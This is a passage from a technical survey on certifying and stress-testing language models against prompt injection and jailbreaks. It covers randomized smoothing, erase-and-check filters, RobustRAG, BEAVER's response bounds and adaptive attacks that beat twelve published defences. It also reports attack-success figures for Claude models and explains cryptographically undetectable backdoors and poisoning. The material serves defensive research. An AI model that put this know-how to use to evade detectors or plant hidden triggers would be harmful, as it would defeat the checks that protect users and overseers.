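where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so r is 1.16.

The proof assumes the worst possible classifier. We know that 1% of the noisy copies get a wrong label, but not where those copies lie. They do the most harm if they all lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. For exactly 1% of the noise to fall beyond it, this boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from x, a distance of 1.16. If the attacker moves the input by 1.16 towards the boundary, the centre of the noise lands on it and half of the copies get the wrong label. Any smaller move leaves a majority for A. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the real classifier might be this worst case.

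The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks far too large for bound propagation. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 allows a change of 8 brightness steps out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 67% for the system tuned to the smallest radius to 44% for the one tuned to the largest.

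Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling and uses a lower confidence limit. The number of samples therefore caps the radius, even when every noisy copy gets the same label. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, 1,000 copies with the same label establish only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 such copies, the radius rises to 1.91. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that certification usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input and describes this as impractical for large models that process both images and text. It studies how much the radius shrinks with fewer samples.

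The certificate covers the smoothed system, not the original network. The 1% of noisy copies with wrong labels may include some that are almost identical to x, and the original network may be wrong about x itself. A company that certifies the majority vote but deploys the original network alone to save money has no guarantee. To keep the guarantee, it has to run the vote for every query and accept any loss of accuracy from the noise. Because the deployed vote uses a finite number of copies, each answer also has a small chance of differing from the ideal one.

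### Hiding and swapping tokens

It makes no sense to add 0.3 to a word, so versions of smoothing for text hide, replace or delete tokens. Suppose a detector sees five randomly chosen tokens of a 100-token email, with the other 95 hidden, and the system repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If an attacker changes three tokens, the chance that a draw shows none of them is

(95 × 94 × 93) / (100 × 99 × 98) = 85.6%.

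In those draws the detector receives the same input as before the change, so at most 14.4% of the votes can switch. If the detector flags the original attack in 70% of draws, it must flag the edited one in at least 55.6%, which is still a majority. But the detector has to recognise an attack from five tokens. If it receives 50 tokens, up to 88% of the votes can switch, and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

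In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea and divide the input as PICO does. The system prompt and the surrounding template always stay visible, and only the untrusted text loses tokens. They fine-tune the model on partly hidden prompts so that it handles missing tokens better. On Llama-3, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result covers only those attacks, however, and the paper's condition for the certified radius is too lenient. In the example above, it would accept any majority, including one of 55%, which three changed tokens could reduce to 40.6%. The certified radii are therefore unreliable unless recalculated with the stricter condition.

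*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives sound certificates for noise that hides tokens and noise that swaps them for random others. Here too the certifier has to find the worst detector consistent with the measured votes. That detector makes its mistakes on texts that the noise rarely produces from the original prompt but often produces from the edited one, since these mistakes do the most damage while barely affecting the measured votes. Finding the most damaging set of texts is a knapsack problem, which involves packing the most value into a bag of limited size.

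They tested detectors that classify requests as harmful or safe, using AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With random swaps, a detector based on GPT-4o kept the same classification for an average of 2.02 changed tokens. When the attacker could change only a padded region at the end of the prompt, a detector based on Llama-3-8B tolerated an average of 6.41 changed tokens. These radii cover typing errors and small edits, but rewording a single sentence can change more tokens.

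*CluCERT* (2025) covers only synonym swaps. It takes the synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, instead of generating them with a language model, so the certificate requires less computation. The certificate has the same weakness against attackers as the synonym boxes in the previous section.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. Its certificate rests on an assumption about the attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formula. If random changes defeat the attack in each copy with probability q, the chance that the vote over N copies is safe is

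Σ C(N,t) q^t (1 − q)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N,

where C(N,t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With q = 0.8 and N = 10 this is 99.4%. To calculate q, the proof assumes that the attack always fails once k or more characters have changed. This may be roughly true of the strings of gibberish that automated attacks produce, where every character matters. It is false for an instruction in ordinary English, which a model can usually still read after a few typing errors.

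*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds. In its tests of two kinds of attack, success rates fell exponentially, rather than dropping to zero, as more characters changed. It replaces the assumption with the weaker one that attacks fail with at least a stated probability after k changes, and estimates that probability from the measured attacks. The resulting bound is more believable, but it covers only attacks whose success rates fall in the same way as those measured.

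### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler argument that needs no noise. Suppose a safety filter recognises a harmful request, and an attacker adds tokens to disguise it. The paper's procedure, *erase-and-check*, deletes each set of tokens the attacker might have added, one set at a time, and runs the filter on each result. If the filter finds any version harmful, the procedure flags the whole prompt. One of the versions is the original request, which the filter recognises, so the procedure flags the prompt whatever tokens the attacker added.

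The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. These are the numbers of filter runs for a 100-token prompt:

| Additions covered | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens anywhere | about 1.3 billion |

Kumar and colleagues built one filter from Llama 2 and trained DistilBERT, a small language model, as another. With DistilBERT on a single graphics chip, the second kind of check took 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. The third kind took 0.32 seconds for two tokens and 28 seconds for six.

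The certified detection rate equals the filter's accuracy on undisguised harmful requests, which was 92% for Llama 2 on 520 requests and 100% for DistilBERT on 120. This is a stronger claim than a test against known attacks can support, because it covers every possible addition up to the limit. But the rate is still estimated from a sample of requests. With no misses in 120 trials, we can be 95% confident only that the filter misses less than 2.5% of requests from the same source.

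Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. When the procedure checked only for additions at the end, both filters still labelled at least 97% of safe prompts correctly. With Llama 2, accuracy fell faster when the procedure also checked for blocks added in the middle.

For PICO, a procedure like this could supply part of what the gate condition assumes. A designer could set the gate to 1 whenever erase-and-check flags an email. To find an injected sentence inside an invoice, the procedure must erase the invoice around it. A 100-token email has 5,050 unbroken passages, and the filter could check them all. It would then catch an injection anywhere in the email if it recognises the injected text in isolation, but it would miss a paraphrase that it doesn't recognise. To avoid flagging honest emails, it would also have to accept every passage in them, including lines such as "please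 pay the account below". The certificate covers only the filter's verdict, not the reply to an email that the filter lets through.

### Answering from each document separately

An assistant that searches the web reads many documents, and an attacker may control only a few of them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence for this case. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model answers a question using documents it has just looked up.) The model answers the question separately from each document or small group of documents, so a hostile document affects only the answer from its own group. The system then combines the answers.

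The guarantee comes from counting votes. Suppose ten documents produce ten answers, eight for 30 June and two for 31 July. An attacker who replaces two documents can at worst change the vote to six to four, so 30 June still wins. An attacker who replaces three can force a tie. The guarantee holds however long or persuasive the hostile documents are, which is an advantage over certificates that limit the number of changed tokens. The method needs about one run of the model per group of documents instead of one in total.

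Free text is harder to count than dates because different wordings can give the same answer, as "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" do. RobustRAG combines answers either by their keywords or while the model generates the final text. According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes a newer certifiable method, RobustRAG's guarantee covers an attacker who knows the defence fully but can add only a bounded number of documents.

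*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws overlapping subsets of the retrieved texts and combines their internal representations. In its standard test, the system retrieves eight texts, at most 20% of them hostile, and draws subsets of three. Rounded down, that limit allows one hostile text, so 35 of the 56 possible subsets contain no hostile text. With three hostile texts, only 10 subsets would contain none.

None of this helps with the hostile invoice, because the employee has asked for a summary of a single email that the attacker wrote in full, and there are no clean documents to outvote it. The method also works less well when the model has to combine facts from several documents than when one document can answer the question.

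### Enumerating the likeliest responses

Most of the certificates so far cover many inputs but reduce the model's behaviour to a label or a short answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, since revised) instead fixes one prompt and bounds the probability that the model's whole response satisfies a rule. The rule can be any deterministic program that checks a finished response, such as a search for forbidden email addresses.

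BEAVER arranges possible responses in a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds a token. One run of the model on an unfinished response gives the probability of every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that a response begins that way. The ends of the branches explored so far form the *frontier*. Each is either a finished response that passes the rule, a finished response that breaks it, or one that BEAVER hasn't resolved yet. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so the probability P of a response that satisfies the rule lies between two bounds:

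(total for finished responses that pass) ≤ P ≤ 1 − (total for finished responses that fail).

The bounds start at 0 and 1 and can only get closer together. Unlike bounds from sampling, they hold with certainty, and they are valid whenever BEAVER stops.

At each step BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved item. If it is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model to extend it, and if it is finished, BEAVER applies the rule. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that has to write a command to list the files in a folder. The rule forbids three strings, including "rm", which deletes files. The first run gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" 0.12, and three other beginnings 0.13 between them. The bounds then change as follows:

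| Finished response | Probability | Verdict | Model runs so far | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | passes | 3 | 0.30 to 1 |
| ls | 0.18 | passes | 3 | 0.48 to 1 |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | passes | 7 | 0.58 to 1 |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | fails | 8 | 0.58 to 0.91 |

BEAVER stops here because it was set to ignore anything with a probability below 0.08. The remaining gap of 0.33 is the total probability of everything it left unresolved.

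The upper bound could have been tighter, because no later token can undo an "rm". Rejecting every response that begins with "rm" or "chmod", which is also forbidden, would have removed 0.17 of the probability at once and lowered the bound to 0.83. BEAVER does this when a violation is permanent.

Exploring responses in any order gives valid bounds, but extending the most probable unfinished response first takes the fewest runs of the model. To resolve everything above a probability cut-off, a verifier must extend every unfinished response whose probability exceeds it. BEAVER extends only those, because a response never becomes more probable as it gets longer. In tests, picking unfinished responses at random in proportion to their probability took up to 2.4 times as many runs.

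Nazeri and colleagues explore the same kind of tree but steer towards harmful responses, using a direction in the model's activations that they associate with harm. The probabilities of the harmful responses they find add up to a lower bound on the total probability of harm. This bound is sound even though the steering is a guess about where to look, but it can only show that a prompt is dangerous, not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the method and ran it with a matching budget on 50 prompts per task. For one model, it certified 20 toxic-language prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 47.

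### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

- In the privacy task, the model sees five names with their email addresses and has to supply the address for a sixth name. The response breaks the rule if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the leaked emails of the company Enron.
- In the code task, the model continues a program in C or C++, and a tool looks for known insecure patterns.
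- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the result.

Each task had 300 prompts, each combining a request with a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave. Responses could have at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others.

A prompt counted as *risky* if BEAVER proved that the response breaks the rule with probability above 10%, as *safe* if BEAVER proved that the probability is at most 10%, and as *open* if it proved neither. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts in that order.

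| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Larger models were not safer. The smallest model had by far the best record on toxicity, and the largest had the highest number of risky prompts in the code task. Each prompt took about two minutes in the code and toxicity tasks and 3.5 seconds in the privacy task, with 32 prompts running at once on one or two GPUs.

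"Safe" here still allows a violation in one response out of ten, and an attacker can try more than once. A stricter limit of 0.1% would require BEAVER to resolve at least 99.9% of the probability. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, it left an average of 22% unresolved. Lowering the cut-off from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduced this only to 18% and took about seven times as many runs of the model.

The difficulty arises partly because a harmless response, such as a refusal, can be phrased in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability, and BEAVER has to resolve them one by one. In a separate test on toxicity, a model's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse in 301 cases. BEAVER proved that the answer was risky in 9 of these cases and safe in 1, and left 291 unresolved. Longer responses make the problem worse, and a useful summary of an invoice is likely to need more than 32 tokens.

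The paper's main alternative to BEAVER draws random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, which also gives bounds that hold with certainty. Over all five models, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity with less than a quarter of the model runs. If a tester accepts 95% confidence, however, the formula for clean trials shows that 29 sampled responses without a violation are enough to put the violation rate below 10%. At 32 tokens each, that takes at most 928 runs of the model, compared with BEAVER's average of 560 for Qwen3-4B on toxicity. Sampling also works for long responses and for models available only through a company's interface, whereas BEAVER needs the probability of every next token. It would probably settle many of the 104 open prompts. However, nearly 5% of prompts with a violation rate of exactly 10% would pass by chance, which matters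 when someone tests thousands of them.

BEAVER's bounds apply only to sampling at a temperature of 1, and other settings need separate treatment. The bounds also rely on the probabilities that the server reports, which vary slightly from run to run, according to Wadhwa and colleagues. Repeating the Qwen3-4B tests with a larger budget changed the counts by at most two prompts per category, partly because of this variation.

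### Exact about responses, statistical about prompts

Each BEAVER bound covers only one prompt. To estimate the share of all prompts that are risky, Wadhwa and colleagues treat their 300 prompts as a random sample and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval. In the privacy task, the model with the fewest risky prompts had 145 out of 300, which gives an interval from 42.6% to 54.1%. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in this task are risky for each of the five models.

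This lower bound is good evidence that the models are insecure, since an attacker needs only one context that works. A similar bound on safety would be much less useful to a defender. If BEAVER had certified all 300 prompts as safe, we could conclude only that more than 99% of this distribution is safe, and an attacker could search for any unsafe prompts that remain. The distribution is also fairly narrow, combining 50 requests with 200 contexts each. For the privacy task, all the contexts come from one invented role and 20 optional sentences.

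There are only 10,000 such combinations, so sampling wasn't necessary. When BEAVER processed the privacy prompts in bulk, it took about 0.4 seconds per prompt. At that rate it could check all 10,000 in a little over an hour per model. If none were risky or open, this would prove a claim about every input in a stated set, without a confidence level, although the claim would still allow violations in up to 10% of responses.

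A second gap is that the rule applies only to the response, whereas the invariant compares the response with a trusted result. Sometimes a designer can write the comparison into the rule, for example by rejecting any summary that contains an account number missing from the company's records. More generally, the tester could take each finished response in the tree and compute its probability under the trusted prompt alone, as well as under the prompt with the hostile email. Adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each response gives the overlap found so far, and the total variation distance is at most 1 minus this overlap. With 22% of the probability unresolved, however, this bound could never fall below 0.22, even if the two prompts produced the same distribution.

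## Searching for an input that breaks the invariant

An attacker doesn't need to know how often the invariant fails, because one email that breaks it is enough. A tester can look for such an email by treating the search as an optimisation problem:

maximise d(U) over all U in A,

where d(U) is the difference between the output and the trusted result, and A is the set of inputs the attacker may use. If the search finds a U with d(U) > ε, the invariant is false. If it finds none, the largest difference it reached is only a lower limit on the true maximum, and a better search might go higher. A failed search proves the invariant only if it covered every member of A.

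### Following the gradient

For images, the standard search method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The gradient of d records how fast d rises as each pixel value increases. PGD moves every pixel a small step η in whichever direction raises d. If the result lies outside A, PGD replaces it with the nearest point inside, which is the projection Π_A, and then repeats:

u_new = Π_A( u + η · sign(∇d(u)) ).

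(The word "descent" comes from the equivalent task of minimising −d.)

This search can find a violation in one step on the small gate from the section on computed bounds. Suppose the attacker starts from the known attack's representation, (1, 0.5), and may change each number by up to 0.2. At the start, the mixture is 0.29 from the trusted encoding. Lowering the first number and raising the second both increase this distance. One step of size 0.15 leads to (0.85, 0.65), where the distance is 1.04, already above a tolerance of 0.8. A second step would lead to (0.7, 0.8), which is outside the box, so the projection moves it back to (0.8, 0.7), where the distance is 1.54.

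This is the true maximum, because the gate's score is linear throughout the box. In a deep network, d usually has many local maxima, and PGD may stop at one below ε while a higher one exists elsewhere. Testers therefore restart PGD from many random points, but however many restarts they use, they can't be sure they have found the highest maximum.

A defence can also make PGD fail without removing any counterexamples. Suppose the designer rounds both numbers to the nearest tenth before passing them to the gate. A tiny change to the input then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves (1, 0.5). But the point (0.8, 0.7) still breaks the property. A tester can find it by computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent and checking the result on the real system.

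In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke published defences that hid their gradients. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues cite that work in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) to support the general rule that a test of a defence is convincing only if the attacker adapts to the defence.

### Searching through text

PGD doesn't transfer directly to text, because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A program can still use the gradient to choose candidate token replacements, then test them on the model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best-known method of this kind, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a 20-token ending. Those 256,000 queries cover only a tiny fraction of the possible endings. The gradient is also a poor guide, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model. Nasr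 and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself.

In one such method, a second language model writes candidate texts, receives feedback on how the target responded, and writes better ones. Human testers do the same by hand. All these searches repeatedly propose candidates, score the responses, select the best, and update whatever produces the next candidates. A gradient search needs the target's weights, but the other searches can work from its outputs alone.

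Scoring candidate inputs causes the most trouble. If the score only records success or failure, the search gets no guidance until it succeeds. Testers therefore add signals of partial progress, such as the probability of the output they want or written comments from another model. The search may then exploit the signal instead of attacking the target. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score, but the researchers learned nothing useful about the defence from it. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

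### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. For each defence, they chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work and assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power.

They used four kinds of attacker. The first was a gradient search, which they tried on a single defence. The second was a language model that they trained during the attack, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. The third was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote new candidates, eight at a time, after seeing earlier attempts and their scores. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in a public competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors could watch the assistant's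 reasoning and actions, then revise their text and try again.

The automated attacks had these success rates:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted text | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on attacks | 100% |
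| StruQ | trains the model on attacks | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | run a separate detector | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | runs a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret | every case tested |
| MELON | runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | 95% |

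The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues generally tested each defence on the benchmark its designers had used. Comparing each row with earlier results for the same defence is more informative. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2%, measured with the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks for assistants that use tools. With the same kind of fixed attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Rates for both defences rose above 95% once the attacker could adapt.

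An automated search succeeded in 76% of its attacks on MELON without explicit information about how MELON worked, and in 95% when given the details. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors as a group succeeded in every scenario.

The invariant covers every hostile email, so one violation refutes it, however much help the search had. The success rates, however, are poor estimates of how many real attacks would succeed, because the search against the detectors received each detector's confidence score, which the sender of a fraudulent invoice would rarely see. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attempts.

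The results for detectors matter most for PICO because its proof assumes that the gate rises on every attack. A PICO system that relied on any one of these four detectors would violate that assumption.

### Success by number of attempts

A model that resists one attack may give in to the hundredth, so a single success rate says little without the number of attempts. Some developers now publish both in their *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's Claude models have the most detailed public record:

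| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | coding | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Opus 5 | newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6. With extra safeguards, Opus 4.6's rate in the graphical interface after 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the last two rows from Anthropic's system card. On the same benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

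The success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if every attempt were independent and had the same odds. At 4.7% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time, but the measured rate for Opus 4.5 was 63%. Its three measured rates closely fit a simple model in which 37% of the scenarios resist every attack in the test and each attempt on the rest succeeds with probability 7.5%. This model predicts rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Other mixtures might fit too, and the scenarios that resisted 100 attempts might not resist a different attacker.

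For the same reason, an average rate per attempt doesn't determine the long-run risk. If attacks succeed 4% of the time in every scenario, 98% of scenarios will have failed after 100 independent attempts, but if attacks always succeed in 4% of scenarios and never in the others, only 4% will have failed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports averages of this kind from OpenAI's own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained to find successful attacks. The average was 3.77% when the instructions were hidden in material the assistant processed. These averages don't show what a persistent attacker would achieve.

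According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Anthropic developed the newer benchmark with Gray Swan, a security company, and the British and American governments' AI institutes, so the company with the best score helped build the test. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older one on which Claude models had become nearly impossible to beat. The attacks are a fixed set, which suggests that the attacker didn't tailor new ones to each model.

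VentureBeat reports that Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, Shade, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 when the model was writing code, or 2.09% with safeguards. The single-attempt rate on the newer benchmark was only 0.5%, but the tests used different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to adaptation. The older Opus 4.6 had a rate of zero in its coding test. We can't tell from the published rates whether the newer model was easier to attack or its test was harder.

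Public competitions give attackers the most freedom to adapt. Competitors beat all 40 challenges in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe another large competition, which focused on instructions hidden in emails, documents and code. Their report has authors from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both government institutes, so developers and outside testers can now study the same attacks.

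The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of a larger set, this result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the newer model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.

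### Turning the invariant into a yes-or-no test

These tests count an attack as successful when a particular event occurs, such as a forbidden action. AgentSecBench, the benchmark by Alpay and Alpay, shows how to derive such an event from a noninterference property. Their definition limits how much hostile text may raise the probability of a bad output. The benchmark replaces "bad output" with a *predicate*, a test with a yes-or-no answer:

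V(x,y) = 1 if the response y contains the forbidden string for task x, and 0 otherwise.

In the invoice attack, the forbidden string could be the attacker's account number. Each hostile text is paired with a harmless one that has the same permitted content. Subtracting the harmless texts' violation rate from the hostile texts' rate estimates the difference that the definition limits.

Alpay and Alpay tested two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, in three situations: a document to be summarised contains a hidden instruction, the model receives another customer's secret, or a software tool's output asks for a forbidden action. They tested each model without a defence and with each of five defences, using eight hostile and eight harmless texts per situation, for 576 runs in total.

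Without a defence, the models chose the forbidden action in 15 of 16 hostile runs and leaked the secret in 3 of 16. They never followed the hidden instruction in the document, but this is weak evidence of security. The test covered only two very small models and eight attacks that didn't adapt, and a different attack might well have succeeded. The benchmark excludes attackers who revise their text over several turns or disguise it.

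Putting markers around the untrusted text raised the number of violations in 48 hostile runs from 18 to 21. The sample is small, so this is weak evidence that markers do harm. By a general formula in Alpay and Alpay's paper, about 740 independent pairs of texts would be enough to estimate the true difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A combination of defences had no violations, but it deleted the forbidden string before the model could read it, so the model had little chance to repeat it.

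More runs would make the estimates more precise but would not extend them to new attacks. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, states formally that, for models that choose among a fixed set of verdicts, the attack success rate estimates vulnerability to only one fixed family of attacks. An attacker who uses a different family can have a much higher success rate.

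### The gap between search and proof

For image classifiers, two measures bound the share of test images that are robust, meaning that the classifier labels them correctly and the label stays the same throughout the input set. *Accuracy under attack* is the share that the classifier labels correctly and for which the attack finds no counterexample. This is an upper bound, since an attack can miss counterexamples. *Certified accuracy* is the share that a verifier proves robust, which is a lower bound because a verifier can fail to prove true properties. The difference between the two is the share of images that neither the attack nor the verifier has settled.

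In the 2026 verification competition, the image classifiers trained to be provably robust had a certified accuracy of about 35% at the larger radius. Across the whole benchmark, the best verifier left 5% of the problems undecided. If the undecided problems were spread evenly, accuracy under the best possible attack would be between 35% and 40%, so the upper bound from search would be close to the lower bound from proof.

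The gap was much wider for the competition's small vision transformers, where the leading verifier left 77 of 200 problems undecided and refuted none. A tester who relied on the failed attacks would score these classifiers at 100%, while the certified score is 61.5%. The gap would be smaller for images in general, because the benchmark's designers selected hard cases. The undecided properties may still be false, since SoundnessBench shows that searches can miss counterexamples.

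For large language models, the gap between the certified score and the score under attack covers almost the whole range. In 98% of cases, attacks on Opus 5 did not succeed within 15 attempts, but verifiers have proved nothing comparable about any model of its size. The certified score is therefore zero, and a better attack could lower the 98%.

### Violations that no efficient search can find

A search can fail because it uses a weak method or too few attempts, but also because violations are computationally hard to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can build a classifier with a violation close to every input, and nobody without a secret key can find the violations efficiently.

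In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a *backdoor*, a hidden way to control the classifier's answer. It then sells applicants a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval. The bank can test the classifier on as many ordinary applications as it likes without discovering the backdoor.

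The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The trainer adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier and treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is for almost every input, the classifier behaves normally. If it is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's output with whatever answer the trainer wants.

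The theorems concern classifiers, but an email assistant could contain the same device. An email with a valid signature would switch the gate off, so the invariant would be false. To find such an email, a tester would have to forge a signature. If one string in 2^256 is valid, a random guess succeeds with probability about 10^−77, and the cryptographic assumption is that no efficient method does much better.

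Goldwasser and colleagues proved several versions of the result, which allow the person inspecting the model different kinds of access:

| Construction | Models covered | What the inspector can use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | any classifier | queries to the model | one-way functions exist |
| Random cosine features | networks with one hidden layer of cosines | weights, training data and random numbers | certain lattice problems are hard |
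| Random ReLU features | networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs | weights, training data and random numbers | the planted clique problem is hard |

(A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Lattice problems underlie some modern encryption, and the planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network.)

An inspector who can read the weights might notice the signature checker but still couldn't find an input that triggers it. In the other two constructions, the inspector can't tell that a backdoor exists. The trainer runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. However, the same small change triggers these backdoors on every input, so anyone who has seen it can reuse it. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because seeing many valid signatures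 doesn't help anyone forge a new one.

The constructions with full access also limit what a verifier can do. Suppose that honest training produces robust networks, and that a dishonest trainer can produce backdoored ones that no efficient program can distinguish from them. A sound verifier can never prove a backdoored network robust, because the network isn't robust. If the verifier were also efficient and often proved honest networks robust, it would tell the two kinds apart, contradicting the assumption. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore return "unknown" for nearly all the honest networks as well. A complete verifier could still settle each case, but it might take impractically long.

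Conversely, if a training method reliably produces networks that an efficient verifier can prove robust, planting a backdoor of this kind will make the proof fail. The signature construction can add a backdoor to any classifier, including these, but hides it only from someone who can do no more than query the network. A designer can therefore avoid the problem by training networks to be provably robust and checking their weights with the verifier.

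Randomised smoothing partly protects against a backdoor without detecting it. Averaging a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input cancels the effect of any change much smaller than the noise, no matter who trained the classifier. However, a trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Further training is a less reliable remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that ordinary gradient training leaves it unchanged.

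All of this requires a dishonest trainer, so it gives us no reason to think that ordinary assistants contain hidden signature checkers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a weaker attacker, who can influence training only through the labels of some examples, which mark certain inputs as triggers. If training on those examples produces a model that recognises new triggers, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

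Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret was a random key that made the rule cryptographically hard. The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, and finding them may be the hardest part in practice. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions.

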